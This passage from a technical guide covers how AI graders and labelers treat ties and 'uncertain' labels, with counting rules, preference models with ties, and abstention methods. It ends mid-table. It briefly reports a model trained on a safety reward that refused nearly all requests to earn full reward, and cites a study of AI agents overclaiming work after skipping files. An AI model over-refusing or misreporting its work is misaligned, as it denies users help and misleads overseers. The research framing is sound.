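Claude gave 57 tie verdicts on 42 pairs, so it called a tie in both orders on only 15 pairs. On the other 27, it picked the better answer in one order and called a tie in the other. A team could recover many lost distinctions by counting one pick and one tie as a win for the picked answer.

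A test using answers with obvious errors would have missed this problem. When one answer was wrong, the three commercial graders still chose the correct one at least 93% of the time in the settings that Zhao and colleagues report.

Which grader calls too many ties also depends on the material. In another 50 pairs, about financial calculations, the worse answer skipped a step in the arithmetic. Under the fourth prompt, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time and DeepSeek only 46%, although DeepSeek had done better than Claude on the general-knowledge pairs. Claude's verdicts on the financial pairs depended far more on the rule for breaking ties than on its wording. Rewording the third and fourth prompts without changing their meaning hardly affected the verdicts, but when a new version required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude called a tie every time.

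### Recovering the lost distinctions with two calls

Zhao and colleagues also tried splitting each comparison into two calls to the grader. In the first, the grader rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts, the links in the reasoning and any missing support. It leaves out source titles, citation marks and other decoration. In the second, it compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

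With this method, all five graders chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of verdicts on pairs where one answer was really better, and never chose the worse one. The three commercial graders still called a tie on every equal pair in the subset the researchers tested. A grader can therefore ignore decoration without ignoring differences in substance.

In the pairs with a real gap, the worse answer is worse because it lacks support. The record includes a field for missing support, so the first call may already do much of the judging. The method may recover less when answers differ in ways the fields do not cover. It also cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5.

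The mild warning did about as well on these pairs with one call. Under the second prompt, graders chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of verdicts, and the three commercial graders never chose the decorated answer on the near-equal pairs. The published results do not include the warning's performance on the equal pairs, where graders had favored the decorated answer most. A team should test the warning on equal pairs before paying for a second call.

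### Counting contradictory verdicts as ties

A team can also obtain ties through an abstention rule, by forcing a choice in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as a tie.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this rule with four small models that judged which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had given the passages different grades, so every pair had a right answer. On one set of queries, Gemma-3-4B chose the right passage in both orders on 50.4% of pairs and the wrong one in both orders on 5.9%. Its choice changed with the order on the remaining 43.7%.

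Gemma's accuracy is therefore 50% if ties count as errors and 89% if they are left out. A single forced choice would score between these figures. Each contradictory pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so average accuracy is

50.4% + 43.7%/2 = about 72%

Asking twice thus reduced the share of pairs with a wrong winner from about 28% to 6%, but left 44% undecided.

Across the models, the grader's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders on about three quarters of the pairs where its two choices contradicted each other. So these ties do not show that the passages were equal or that Gemma was uncertain, and a confidence cutoff would have missed most of them.

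Some systems let the grader call a tie and also have it judge each pair in both orders. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), the grader may answer "no preference", because two solutions can be equally right or equally wrong and forcing a choice would add noise. If its verdicts in the two orders disagree, the program picks a winner at random.

### What forced comparisons can recover

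When AI graders compare two answers directly, they can often find a real difference that their separate scores don't show. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so about 60% of 7,000 pairs had tied scores. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly, it called 3.9% of them ties. The comparison prompt was close to a forced choice, since it allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

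In 3,662 pairs, the two answers received the same score when graded separately, although the reference scores showed that one was better. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for the smallest differences in reference scores to 94.1% for the largest. Treating all these pairs as ties would have discarded almost four right verdicts for each wrong one.

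This is good evidence for making a grader choose when the answers are known to differ. It is weaker evidence for forced choice in general, because the 3,662 pairs excluded every pair that the reference scores rated equal, where any choice of winner would be arbitrary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives an example. When GPT-4o-mini scored two sets of responses separately, the scores differed by only 0.19 points on average on a 10-point scale, which was not a significant difference. In direct comparisons it still picked winners, and its choice often flipped, including on questions where the scores were almost the same.

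Direct comparisons also do not always help when there are more than two answers. In the best-of-N study, graders chose the best of four answers by either scoring each one or comparing all six pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini, scoring achieved 26% of the possible improvement over a random pick, while comparing pairs achieved only 12%. With GPT-5, scoring achieved 80% and comparing pairs 69%. Both tests were small, with 100 requests for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5.

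### When to allow ties

The two possible mistakes distort results differently. Suppose system A gives the better answer in a share a of pairs, system B does in a share b, and the answers are equal in a share t. A's true lead is a − b. If a grader wrongly turns a share m of each system's wins into ties, then

measured lead = (1 − m)(a − b)

Unneeded ties therefore shrink the lead but do not reverse it. If the grader must choose and gives A a share f of the equal pairs, then

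measured lead = (a − b) + (2f − 1)t

Suppose A's answer is better in 40% of pairs, B's is better in 20%, and the two are equal in the other 40%. A's true lead is 20 points. If the grader turns 28.5% of the wins into ties, as Claude did under the fourth prompt, A's measured lead falls to about 14 points. A forced choice keeps the lead at 20 points if the grader splits the equal pairs evenly. But if B's answers include citations and the grader gives B four fifths of the equal pairs, B leads by four points.

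AI graders should be allowed to call a tie when many pairs may be equally good and the answers differ in a visible feature that could sway them, such as length or citations. Showing each pair in both orders balances the effect of position, but it doesn't correct for a feature that one system's answers always have. If the verdicts are used to train a reward model, that model may learn to reward the feature too. The prompt should state which differences are too small to matter and which may break a tie.

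Forbidding ties makes sense when the system has to pick one answer anyway and there is good reason to think the answers differ. If the grader called a tie, the system would have to pick at random and would be right half the time, whereas GPT-5 was right 78.5% of the time on pairs with tied scores. A team that wants fewer wrong winners can still make the grader choose twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and send the pair to a person if the verdicts contradict each other.

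A tie is the wrong label when the grader lacks the evidence to compare the answers, for example because the transcript is incomplete. A separate "can't tell" label keeps such pairs from counting as evidence that the two systems are equally good.

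## Counting uncertain labels in scores, decisions and reward-model training

A team that lets graders choose "uncertain" has to decide how to count those labels, and that decision can double the reported failure rate. In training, it determines what a reward model learns from pairs of answers that people found equal or could not compare.

### Five counting rules

Suppose a grader passes 600 of 1,000 outputs, fails 200 and marks 200 uncertain. If all its definite labels are correct and 80 of the uncertain outputs deserve to fail, the true failure rate is 28%.

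| Rule for "uncertain" | Reported failure rate | Effect if the same rule decides what to release |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 25% | The 200 outputs still need a decision |
| Split in half | 30% | Releasing a random half lets through about 40 bad outputs and blocks about 60 good ones |
| Count as fail | 40% | Blocks 120 good outputs |
| Count as pass | 20% | Lets through 80 bad outputs |
| Send to a person | 28%, if the reviewers are right | No wrong decisions, but 200 reviews |

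Counting "uncertain" as a fail makes false alarms more likely, and counting it as a pass makes missed failures more likely. The other rules can err in either direction. If F is the share of fails, U the share of uncertain labels, and r the share of uncertain outputs that deserve to fail, then

true failure rate = F + rU

Counting "uncertain" as a pass sets r to 0, counting it as a fail sets r to 1, and splitting it evenly sets r to ½. Dropping it sets r to the failure rate among the decided outputs, here 25%. Each rule gives the right rate only if its value of r is correct. In the mock trials, most "not proven" votes would otherwise have been "not guilty", and dropping or splitting them made a fall in the guilty share appear to be a rise.

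A team can estimate r by having a person review a random sample of the uncertain outputs. If 20 of 50 should fail, r is about 40% and the failure rate is about 28%, with a margin of error of less than three percentage points. That is accurate enough for a report, but it doesn't determine which of the other 150 uncertain outputs to release.

The counting rule can also change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose a grader fails 10% of system A's outputs and marks 30% "uncertain", while it fails 15% of system B's outputs and marks 5% "uncertain". A has the lower failure rate if "uncertain" counts as a pass (10% against 15%), but twice B's rate if it counts as a fail (40% against 20%). Reporting both rates shows readers that the ranking depends on outputs the grader left undecided. Counting "uncertain" as a pass also rewards developers whose systems are hard to check, for example because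 the systems keep poor records of their actions.

### Ties in human preference votes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, compared counting rules on Chatbot Arena votes, using pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes that named a winner). The median share of ties was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% across close pairs, in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. A tie is therefore some evidence that two models are close, and dropping ties discards that evidence.

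Lee defines a model's margin as its share of the votes minus 50%. For each rule, the table gives the margin that nine tenths of the pairs exceeded and Lee's estimate of how many votes a study needs for a 90% chance of detecting a margin that small.

| Rule for ties | Margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Half a vote to each model | 10.5 points | 300 |
| Count against the first model | 9.3 points | 385 |

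Dropping ties makes the models look easier to tell apart than they are, but by less than the rise from 186 votes to 300 suggests. Lee's formula treats every vote as a full win or loss, but ties counted as half votes vary less. Allowing for this, about 235 votes would be enough. A team that drops ties also needs to collect about 235, because if 21% are ties, only about 186 will name a winner. Dropping ties therefore inflates the lead but hardly changes how sensitive the test is. A team that drops ties and budgets for 186 votes in total will collect too few.

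The order of models on a leaderboard seems to depend little on the rule. Chen and colleagues rated models on about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, counting both ties and "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Ratings based only on votes that named a winner had a correlation of .999 with these. But dropping ties can stretch the leads without changing the order. On their scale, a lead of Δ points means that the stronger model's expected share of the votes is

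1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Suppose one model wins 40% of comparisons, loses 20% and ties the rest. Its lead is about 70 Elo points if each tie counts as half a win and about 120 if ties are dropped. Both rules ignore the information about quality in a "both are bad" label, so two models that always fail together get the same ratings as two that always succeed together.

Ties can also result from the question rather than the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws, which made up 30–40% of votes in three datasets, were about 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. If a strong and a weak model both name the right capital city, the draw reveals little about their abilities, but a rating system that updates after every vote will still move their ratings closer together. In the same paper, ignoring draws in these updates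 improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%. Dropping ties may therefore suit predictions of which model wins, but not reports of how often users would notice a difference.

### A middle category in a safety classifier

Content-safety classifiers give the clearest example of one set of labels being counted under two rules. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers that label text safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. To create examples of controversial text, the developers trained a strict and a lenient classifier on half of their data and had both label the other half. They marked the items on which the two disagreed as "controversial", then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The label therefore covers items between a low threshold for "unsafe" and a high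 one, and doesn't indicate whether evidence is missing.

Users can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The developers also trained a version of the 4-billion-parameter model that lacks the middle label. The table compares the two modes and this version on several collections of user prompts. The F1 score is high only if a classifier finds most of the unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms.

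| Test set | Two labels | "Controversial" as unsafe | "Controversial" as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average of all seven sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

No single rule suits every test set, because the people who built the sets used different standards for what counts as unsafe. Strict mode flags many prompts that labelers considered safe in ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which have permissive standards, while loose mode misses prompts that labelers considered unsafe in Aegis, which has a strict one. Averaged over the seven sets, the middle label brings no improvement under either fixed rule, and its benefit comes from letting users match the rule to their own policy.

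The published averages overstate that benefit for most users because they use whichever mode scored better on each test set. The 8-billion-parameter model's published average on English prompts is 90.0. With one mode throughout, it would be 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of a competing classifier, PolyGuard. A company could fairly choose a mode for each policy, but it should use a separate sample of labeled items to make that choice. Users could get a similar choice from a two-label classifier that returns a probability by moving its cutoff.

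The rule mattered less when Qwen3Guard judged a model's answers instead of users' prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, scores in the two modes differed by less than two points on six of seven English test sets and by about six points on the other. The Qwen Team suggests that some test sets allow borderline prompts because a model may still answer them safely, while others treat the prompts themselves as a risk.

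The developers also used the classifier's labels as rewards for training a small language model, with "controversial" counting against the model. In one version, the model earned 1 if both its reasoning and its answer were "safe", and 0 otherwise. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, with reasoning mode off, the share of answers that a separate classifier rated safe rose from 65% to 100%. Refusals rose from 13% to 97%, since refusing was an easy way to earn the full reward. A second version also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, which brought refusals down to 5% with 98% of answers still safe. The experiment can't show how much of the refusing came from the counting rule, because the first reward gave no credit for helpfulness, but the result is a reason to check for refusals when borderline content earns nothing.

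### "Equal" and "incomparable" in reward-model training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. A person could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they could not compare them. In the training data, the researchers counted an "equal" mark as half a preference for each clip and left out pairs that people could not compare.

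Their reward model adds up the predicted reward over each clip. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning such scores into preferences, the probability that clip 1 beats clip 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, so only the gap between them matters. With μ₁ and μ₂ as the shares of the preference that go to each clip, training minimizes

loss = −μ₁ log P(1 beats 2) − μ₂ log P(2 beats 1)

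If a person prefers clip 1, then μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and the loss keeps falling as clip 1's reward rises further above clip 2's. If the person marks the clips as equal, μ₁ and μ₂ are both ½, and the loss is lowest when the rewards are the same (0.69, compared with 0.81 when they differ by 1). An "equal" label therefore trains the model to give both clips the same reward. When a program replaced the human labelers in tests, two clips often tied because neither had earned any points. Christiano and colleagues noted that such ties are informative as long as they are not too common.

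When a labeler lacks the evidence to compare two clips, the right treatment is to leave the pair out of training, so the model learns nothing about it. Counting the pair as half a preference for each clip would teach the model that the clips are equally good, which is right only when the labeler judged them equal. If a single "uncertain" label covers both cases, treating every such label the same way will be wrong for one of them.

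Counting an "equal" label as half a preference for each clip loses information even when the clips are really tied. A hundred "equal" labels on a pair produce the same total loss as 50 votes for each clip, so the loss doesn't distinguish labelers who agree that the clips are equal from labelers who are sharply split.

### A preference model with ties

Bradley-Terry has no probability for a tie, because the chances of winning and losing always add up to 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two older models that do. In the first, which P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, a judge perceives the difference between two items with some error and calls a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold. With a reward gap d and a tie parameter ν of at least 1, the probabilities are

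P(win) = e^d / (e^d + ν)

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + νe^d)

P(tie) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss)

The threshold is the natural logarithm of ν. When ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the model becomes Bradley-Terry again.

With a tie parameter of 2 and a reward gap of 1, the chance of a win is 2.718/4.718, or about 0.58, since e is about 2.718. The chance of a loss is 1/6.437, or about 0.16, which leaves about 0.27 for a tie (the three add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding). The next table gives the chances for other reward gaps.

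| Reward gap | Win | Tie | Loss | Win under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

If people call ties in this way, both simple counting rules distort the rewards. Suppose the true gap is 1 and a team fits Bradley-Terry to a large number of votes. If the team drops the ties, the better answer wins 79% of the remaining votes and the fitted gap is about 1.31, which exaggerates the difference, as dropping ties did for the Chatbot Arena margins. If the team splits the ties between the two answers, the better answer gets 71% of the votes and the fitted gap is about 0.90, which is too small.

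But dropping ties is harmless under the second model, which Roger Davidson published in 1970. In that model, ties reduce the probabilities of a win and a loss by the same proportion, as in Luce's choice rule. The ratio of wins to losses therefore stays the same as in Bradley-Terry, and the gap fitted after dropping ties is correct. A team can find out which model is closer to its data by comparing how ties become rarer as the reward gap grows with what each model predicts.

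### Training with and without ties

Developers often avoid the problem by discarding close pairs. Those of Llama 3, for instance, trained only on pairs in which one answer was clearly better. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. An answer's implied reward depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

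r = β log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Another term cancels out in comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of keeping close pairs in the training data for translation and summarization models. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the most similar scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the models worse at their tasks. Treating the same pairs as ties, in versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, worked about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone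 and kept the trained models closer to the starting model.

The effect on the implied rewards was larger. The table gives results for new pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, half of them tied, with β at 0.1. The last column is the standard deviation of the reward gap on tied pairs, where the gap should be near zero.

| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Tied pairs recognized | Spread of gaps on tied pairs |
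|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, tied pairs added as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, tied pairs marked as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A model trained only on clear pairs strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, and which one it preferred was unpredictable. Its score gaps on ties were often as large as its average gap on clear pairs, 8.2. Marking ties during training mostly removed these false preferences, but the model then recognized fewer of the clear pairs. The comparison also favors the Rao-Kupper version, because the researchers used the Rao-Kupper formula to decide which pairs the models treated as ties.

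These results are good evidence against forcing a winner on close pairs and training on it. They are weaker evidence against splitting a tie into half a preference for each answer, because ordinary DPO received each tied pair as a win for one answer. The ties also came from automatic scores or a model's own rewards, and people may call ties for other reasons, such as not having read both answers.

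*RENEW* (2026) did compare dropping ties with splitting them. It trained models to predict how three simple puzzle environments would change, using a program that judged which of two predictions was closer to the truth and called a tie when their errors were exactly equal. Counting a tie as half a preference for each prediction, instead of dropping it, had small effects with no consistent direction. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, one method's final error fell from 0.115 to 0.086, while another's rose from 0.078 to 0.085. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

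*Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same false preferences in generated video that appeared in translation. A reward model based on Bradley-Terry often gives the two videos in a tied pair quite different scores, so the developers trained theirs with a formula that includes ties, to keep the gap near zero. These false gaps matter most when a second model trains on the rewards, because it can get higher rewards by imitating whatever happened to separate two equally good answers. The treatment of ties will probably matter little if a team only needs to pick the better of two clearly different answers.

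### Deferring to meet an error limit

The fifth counting rule sends uncertain items to a person, which requires a method for choosing those items. Researchers have developed abstention rules that use labeled examples to set the confidence cutoff, with a guarantee about the error rate among accepted verdicts.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, begin with a calibration set, a few hundred items that people have already judged. They start with a very high cutoff, which accepts few of the AI grader's verdicts, and lower it step by step. At each step they count the accepted verdicts that disagree with people and calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. They keep the lowest cutoff they reach before that upper bound exceeds the limit. For a limit α and a risk of failure δ, the guarantee is that

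P(the grader agrees with people, given that its confidence reaches the cutoff) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose both α and δ are 10%. If a cutoff accepts 200 calibration items, at most 14 of the verdicts (7%) may be wrong. The difference between 7% and 10% allows for a lucky choice of calibration items. Even a cutoff with no errors at all must accept at least 22 items before it can meet the limit.

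The guarantee holds even for a poor grader or poor confidence scores, but the grader may then have to defer almost everything. Jung and colleagues therefore replaced the model's own confidence with the level of agreement among several simulated human annotators, which they created by showing the model examples of different people's preferences. They also arranged three models from cheapest to most expensive. Each model passed the items it was unsure of to the next, and the system abstained if the last one was unsure too.

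On pairs of summaries with a 90% agreement target, this system judged 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, just above the promised 90% of trials. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every pair. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts only when its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the items but met the target in only 42% of trials. On a set of Chatbot Arena conversations, the sequence of models agreed with people more than 80% of the time while covering 79.1% of the items. These models are several generations old, so the coverage figures are a poor guide to current graders, but the method works with any grader.

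*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts more verdicts but gives a weaker guarantee. The grader compares each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities and treats a result near 50% as uncertain. During calibration, each correct accepted verdict adds α, the error limit, to a running total, and each wrong one subtracts 1 − α. A cutoff is acceptable if the total is at least 1. With 200 accepted items and α at 10%, this allows 19 errors, while Jung and colleagues' rule allows 14. The error rate stays within the limit on average over many calibration sets, but a particular set may produce a cutoff whose error rate exceeds it.

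The table gives the results for a 10% limit on two collections of answer pairs.

| Grader | MT-Bench, error with no deferral | MT-Bench, coverage | RewardBench, error with no deferral | RewardBench, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 50.4% | 15.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 50.2% | 12.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 13.4% | 93.5% |

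The average error among accepted verdicts was just under 10% in every case. On MT-Bench, this required deferring about half or more of the pairs. A 5% limit reduced coverage there to only 1.8% for the smallest grader and 7.2% for the largest.

Badshah and colleagues left out every pair that people had called a tie, so their guarantee covers only pairs where people chose a winner. In real use, the grader will also see ties, and naming a winner for a tie is an error. If a fifth of the accepted pairs were ties, and the grader were wrong on 10% of the rest, 28% of its accepted verdicts would be wrong. The grader would probably defer more often on ties, but a team can only be sure by including them in the calibration set.

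### Looking for evidence before deferring

If a grader is uncertain because it lacks facts, finding them may be cheaper than asking a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* describes a system that searches the web when the grader is unsure, with separate cutoffs for verdicts before and after the search. The paper tests four graders on answers to factual questions from four collections. With a 20% error limit, searching raised Qwen3-8B's coverage from 7% to 82% on one collection, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 4% to 100% on another. Error rates stayed within the limits on average.

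With a 20% error limit, up to one in five accepted verdicts can still be wrong. With a 5% limit, every grader's coverage was at most 2% on the two hardest collections, even with the search. The search made the grader less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, which may be appropriate if the search results conflict. The formal guarantee applies to a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance, but the main results use the best of many pairs tried on the calibration data. The developers also report a more cautious version that corrects for this.

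Simpler systems defer when repeated verdicts disagree. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had a model grade students' short science answers ten times each and kept a grade only if enough of the runs agreed. This method doesn't guarantee a limit on errors. The table compares the loosest and strictest agreement requirements they used.

| Labels | Coverage, loose to strict | Accuracy on graded answers |
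|---|---|---|
| Two (correct or incorrect) | 98.2% to 85.6% | 77.4% to 81.1% |
| Five | 92.8% to 54.0% | 59.3% to 64.1% |

These figures imply that the model had been right on about 52% of the answers that only the strict two-label rule deferred, which is little better than chance. With five labels, it had been right on about 53% of the newly deferred answers. The strict rule deferred almost two fifths of the answers in that case, but the model was right on only 64% of the rest. Errors can remain because a model can make the same mistake all ten times it grades an answer.

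### Which items to send, and which errors to limit

Expert labels help most when the grader's uncertainty comes from its lack of knowledge rather than from disagreement among experts. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* tested a way to separate these two sources of uncertainty on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people. The task was to predict how the labels for each pair were divided. Sending experts the 10% of items with the highest estimated lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than sending them the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. But sending them the items with the fewest existing labels worked almost as well, so it is worth trying first.

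The deferred items still need a counting rule if nobody reviews them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* flags them for human review, but its developers reviewed none of them and left them out of their error rates. A company that did the same and published the failure rate among accepted verdicts would be dropping the uncertain items. The accepted items are usually easier, so that rate may differ greatly from the rate for all outputs.

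An overall error limit also gives little protection against missed failures when failures are rare. If 5% of the accepted items deserve to fail, a grader that passes everything has an error rate of only 5%, which meets a 10% limit. A team that needs to catch failures should set a separate limit on the share of deserved fails that the grader passes, and calibrate it on items that experts have failed. By the same calculation as before, guaranteeing that the grader misses no more than 10% of deserved fails, with a 10% risk that the guarantee is wrong, takes at least 22 expert-failed items even if the grader misses none of them. When 5% of outputs deserve to fail, experts would have to review about 440 random outputs to find 22.

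## Testing a new label set before relying on it

A team can measure how a third option changes its adverse rate by having people and AI graders judge the same items with and without that option. It should test both, because results for one may not hold for the other. Reiter and colleagues found that asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that AI graders called offensive by 2.7 points. Results for one AI grader may not hold for another either. Putting six tweets in a prompt instead of one raised the share labeled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

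### Building the item set

A random sample of outputs may contain few that should fail and few that lack evidence, so the team should add items whose correct label it already knows.

| Kind of item | How to get it | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass or fail | Keep outputs that several experts, working separately, label the same way, with as many fails as passes | The definite label |
| Missing evidence | Remove the part of the record that settles the question | "Can't tell" |
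| Conflicting evidence | Edit one source so that it contradicts another of equal standing | "Conflicting", or "uncertain" if that label covers conflicts |
| True tie, for comparisons | Pair an answer with an exact copy, or with a rewording that people have judged equal | "Tie" |

These items show how judges treat each kind of case. The team still needs a random sample of ordinary outputs to learn how much its reported failure rate will change.

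Removing the evidence doesn't always make an item undecidable, because an AI grader may already know the answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test in which graders received 300 claims with evidence written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 of them, and 63% of those verdicts matched the reference label. A model with 27 billion parameters did so on 21, and 81% matched. The verdicts were therefore not random guesses. Invented medical visits avoid this problem, since no model can have learned what the clinician said.

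Pairs of identical answers are the only ties that need no checking, but they are also the easiest to judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 40 such pairs, and all three called every pair a tie. When the two answers met the same requirements in different words, the same models named a winner in 26%, 99% and 100% of verdicts. One of the models also picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. Counting those as identical answers would have raised its error rate on identical pairs to 67%, although it made no mistakes on the 40 pairs that contained text.

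For each tie in the test, the team should include a pair in which one answer is clearly better, because ties alone can't show whether a prompt makes a grader worse at choosing the better answer. On 102 new requests, Usami and colleagues tested two graders with a neutral and a strict prompt. Neither grader preferred one of two identical answers under either prompt. But when one answer was better, the strict prompt reduced correct choices from 82% to 59% for one grader and from 87% to 79% for the other.

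### Assigning people to forms

In a split-ballot experiment, the team randomly assigns each labeler to only one form. Both groups should judge the same items, in random order, with identical screens and instructions except for the third option. The main measure should be the adverse share of all items, for the reasons given in the theory of third options.

The number of judgments depends on the two rates, p₁ and p₂, that the team wants to tell apart:

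n per form = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For a fall from 39% to 29%, about the size of the fall in the mock trials, the formula gives

7.85 × (0.238 + 0.206) / 0.01 = about 350

A test needs many more judgments when failures are rare. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 5% to 3% takes about 1,500 judgments per form, which is another reason to add items that deserve to fail.

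The formula assumes that every judgment is independent. If each labeler judges m items, a strict labeler adds m strict judgments, so the team has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between labelers. The table shows the result for the 350 judgments at two values of ρ.

| Items per labeler | Judgments per form, ρ = 0.05 | Labelers per form | Judgments per form, ρ = 0.29 | Labelers per form |
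|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| 10 | about 510 | 51 | about 1,260 | 126 |
| 50 | about 1,210 | 24 | about 5,320 | 106 |

The higher value of ρ is realistic for subjective tasks. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), where three people rated emojis that models had chosen for sentences, differences between the raters made up 29.1% of the random variation. With ρ that high, raising the load from 10 items per labeler to 50 more than quadruples the number of judgments but reduces the number of labelers needed by only 20. Kern and colleagues had about 180 labelers on each form, gave each up to 50 tweets, and adjusted their tests for the grouping.

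A small pilot helps to set these numbers. For comparisons between two models, Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and calculates the full sample size from the difference it finds. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the full sample needs about 731 votes. But the margin of error on 50 votes is about 14 points, so the true difference could be much larger or zero. It is safer to use the pilot to estimate the ordinary adverse rate and base the sample size on the smallest change that would matter to the company.

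The option may still be harmful even if the test finds no significant difference. With 350 independent judgments per form, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the true rate could have fallen by seven points even if the two observed rates are equal. Narrowing the margin to three points takes about 2,000 judgments per form.

Showing labelers some items twice without telling them reveals how consistent they are. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled passages from research papers, and each unknowingly saw 80 passages twice. One gave the same label both times on 61 of the passages, and the other on 67. One labeler also marked 5.6% of passages from recent papers as "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in a later batch done on a different day. Such drift would look like an effect of the third option if a team used only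 the old form one week and only the new one the next.

### Running AI graders on both forms

An AI grader can judge every item under both forms, because a new conversation carries nothing over from the last one. Each request should contain one item, and the model version, host and settings should stay the same.

The team should first run the unchanged form twice to learn how often verdicts flip by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) turned off response caching for such reruns. With caching on, the system may return a stored answer, which would make the grader look perfectly consistent.

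The team has to measure how often verdicts flip by chance on its own items, because the rate can be low but rises on harder items. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents that had skipped some files admitted it. It received the same request eight times for each of 774 cases and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them. A single verdict differed from the majority 2.3% of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree on at most about 18 of 400 items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a higher average flip rate, 13.6%, for two older, smaller models on 29 close pairs of answers, with rates above 20% on over a quarter of the pairs.

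Verdicts that are consistent across identical runs can still change when the task's design or wording changes. Across the models Reiter and colleagues tested, median chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 between identical runs but 0.76 between different task designs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

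A third run can separate the effect of the third option from the effect of simply changing the prompt. In this run, the grader gets the old form, reworded but still with only two labels. If the rewording lowers the adverse rate as much as the new form does, the team has no evidence that the third option caused the drop.

### The table of movements

Suppose a grader has judged the same 400 items under both forms. The rows show its labels under forced choice, and the columns show its labels with the third option.

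| | Fail | Pass | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail under forced choice | 100 | 12 | 48 | 160 |
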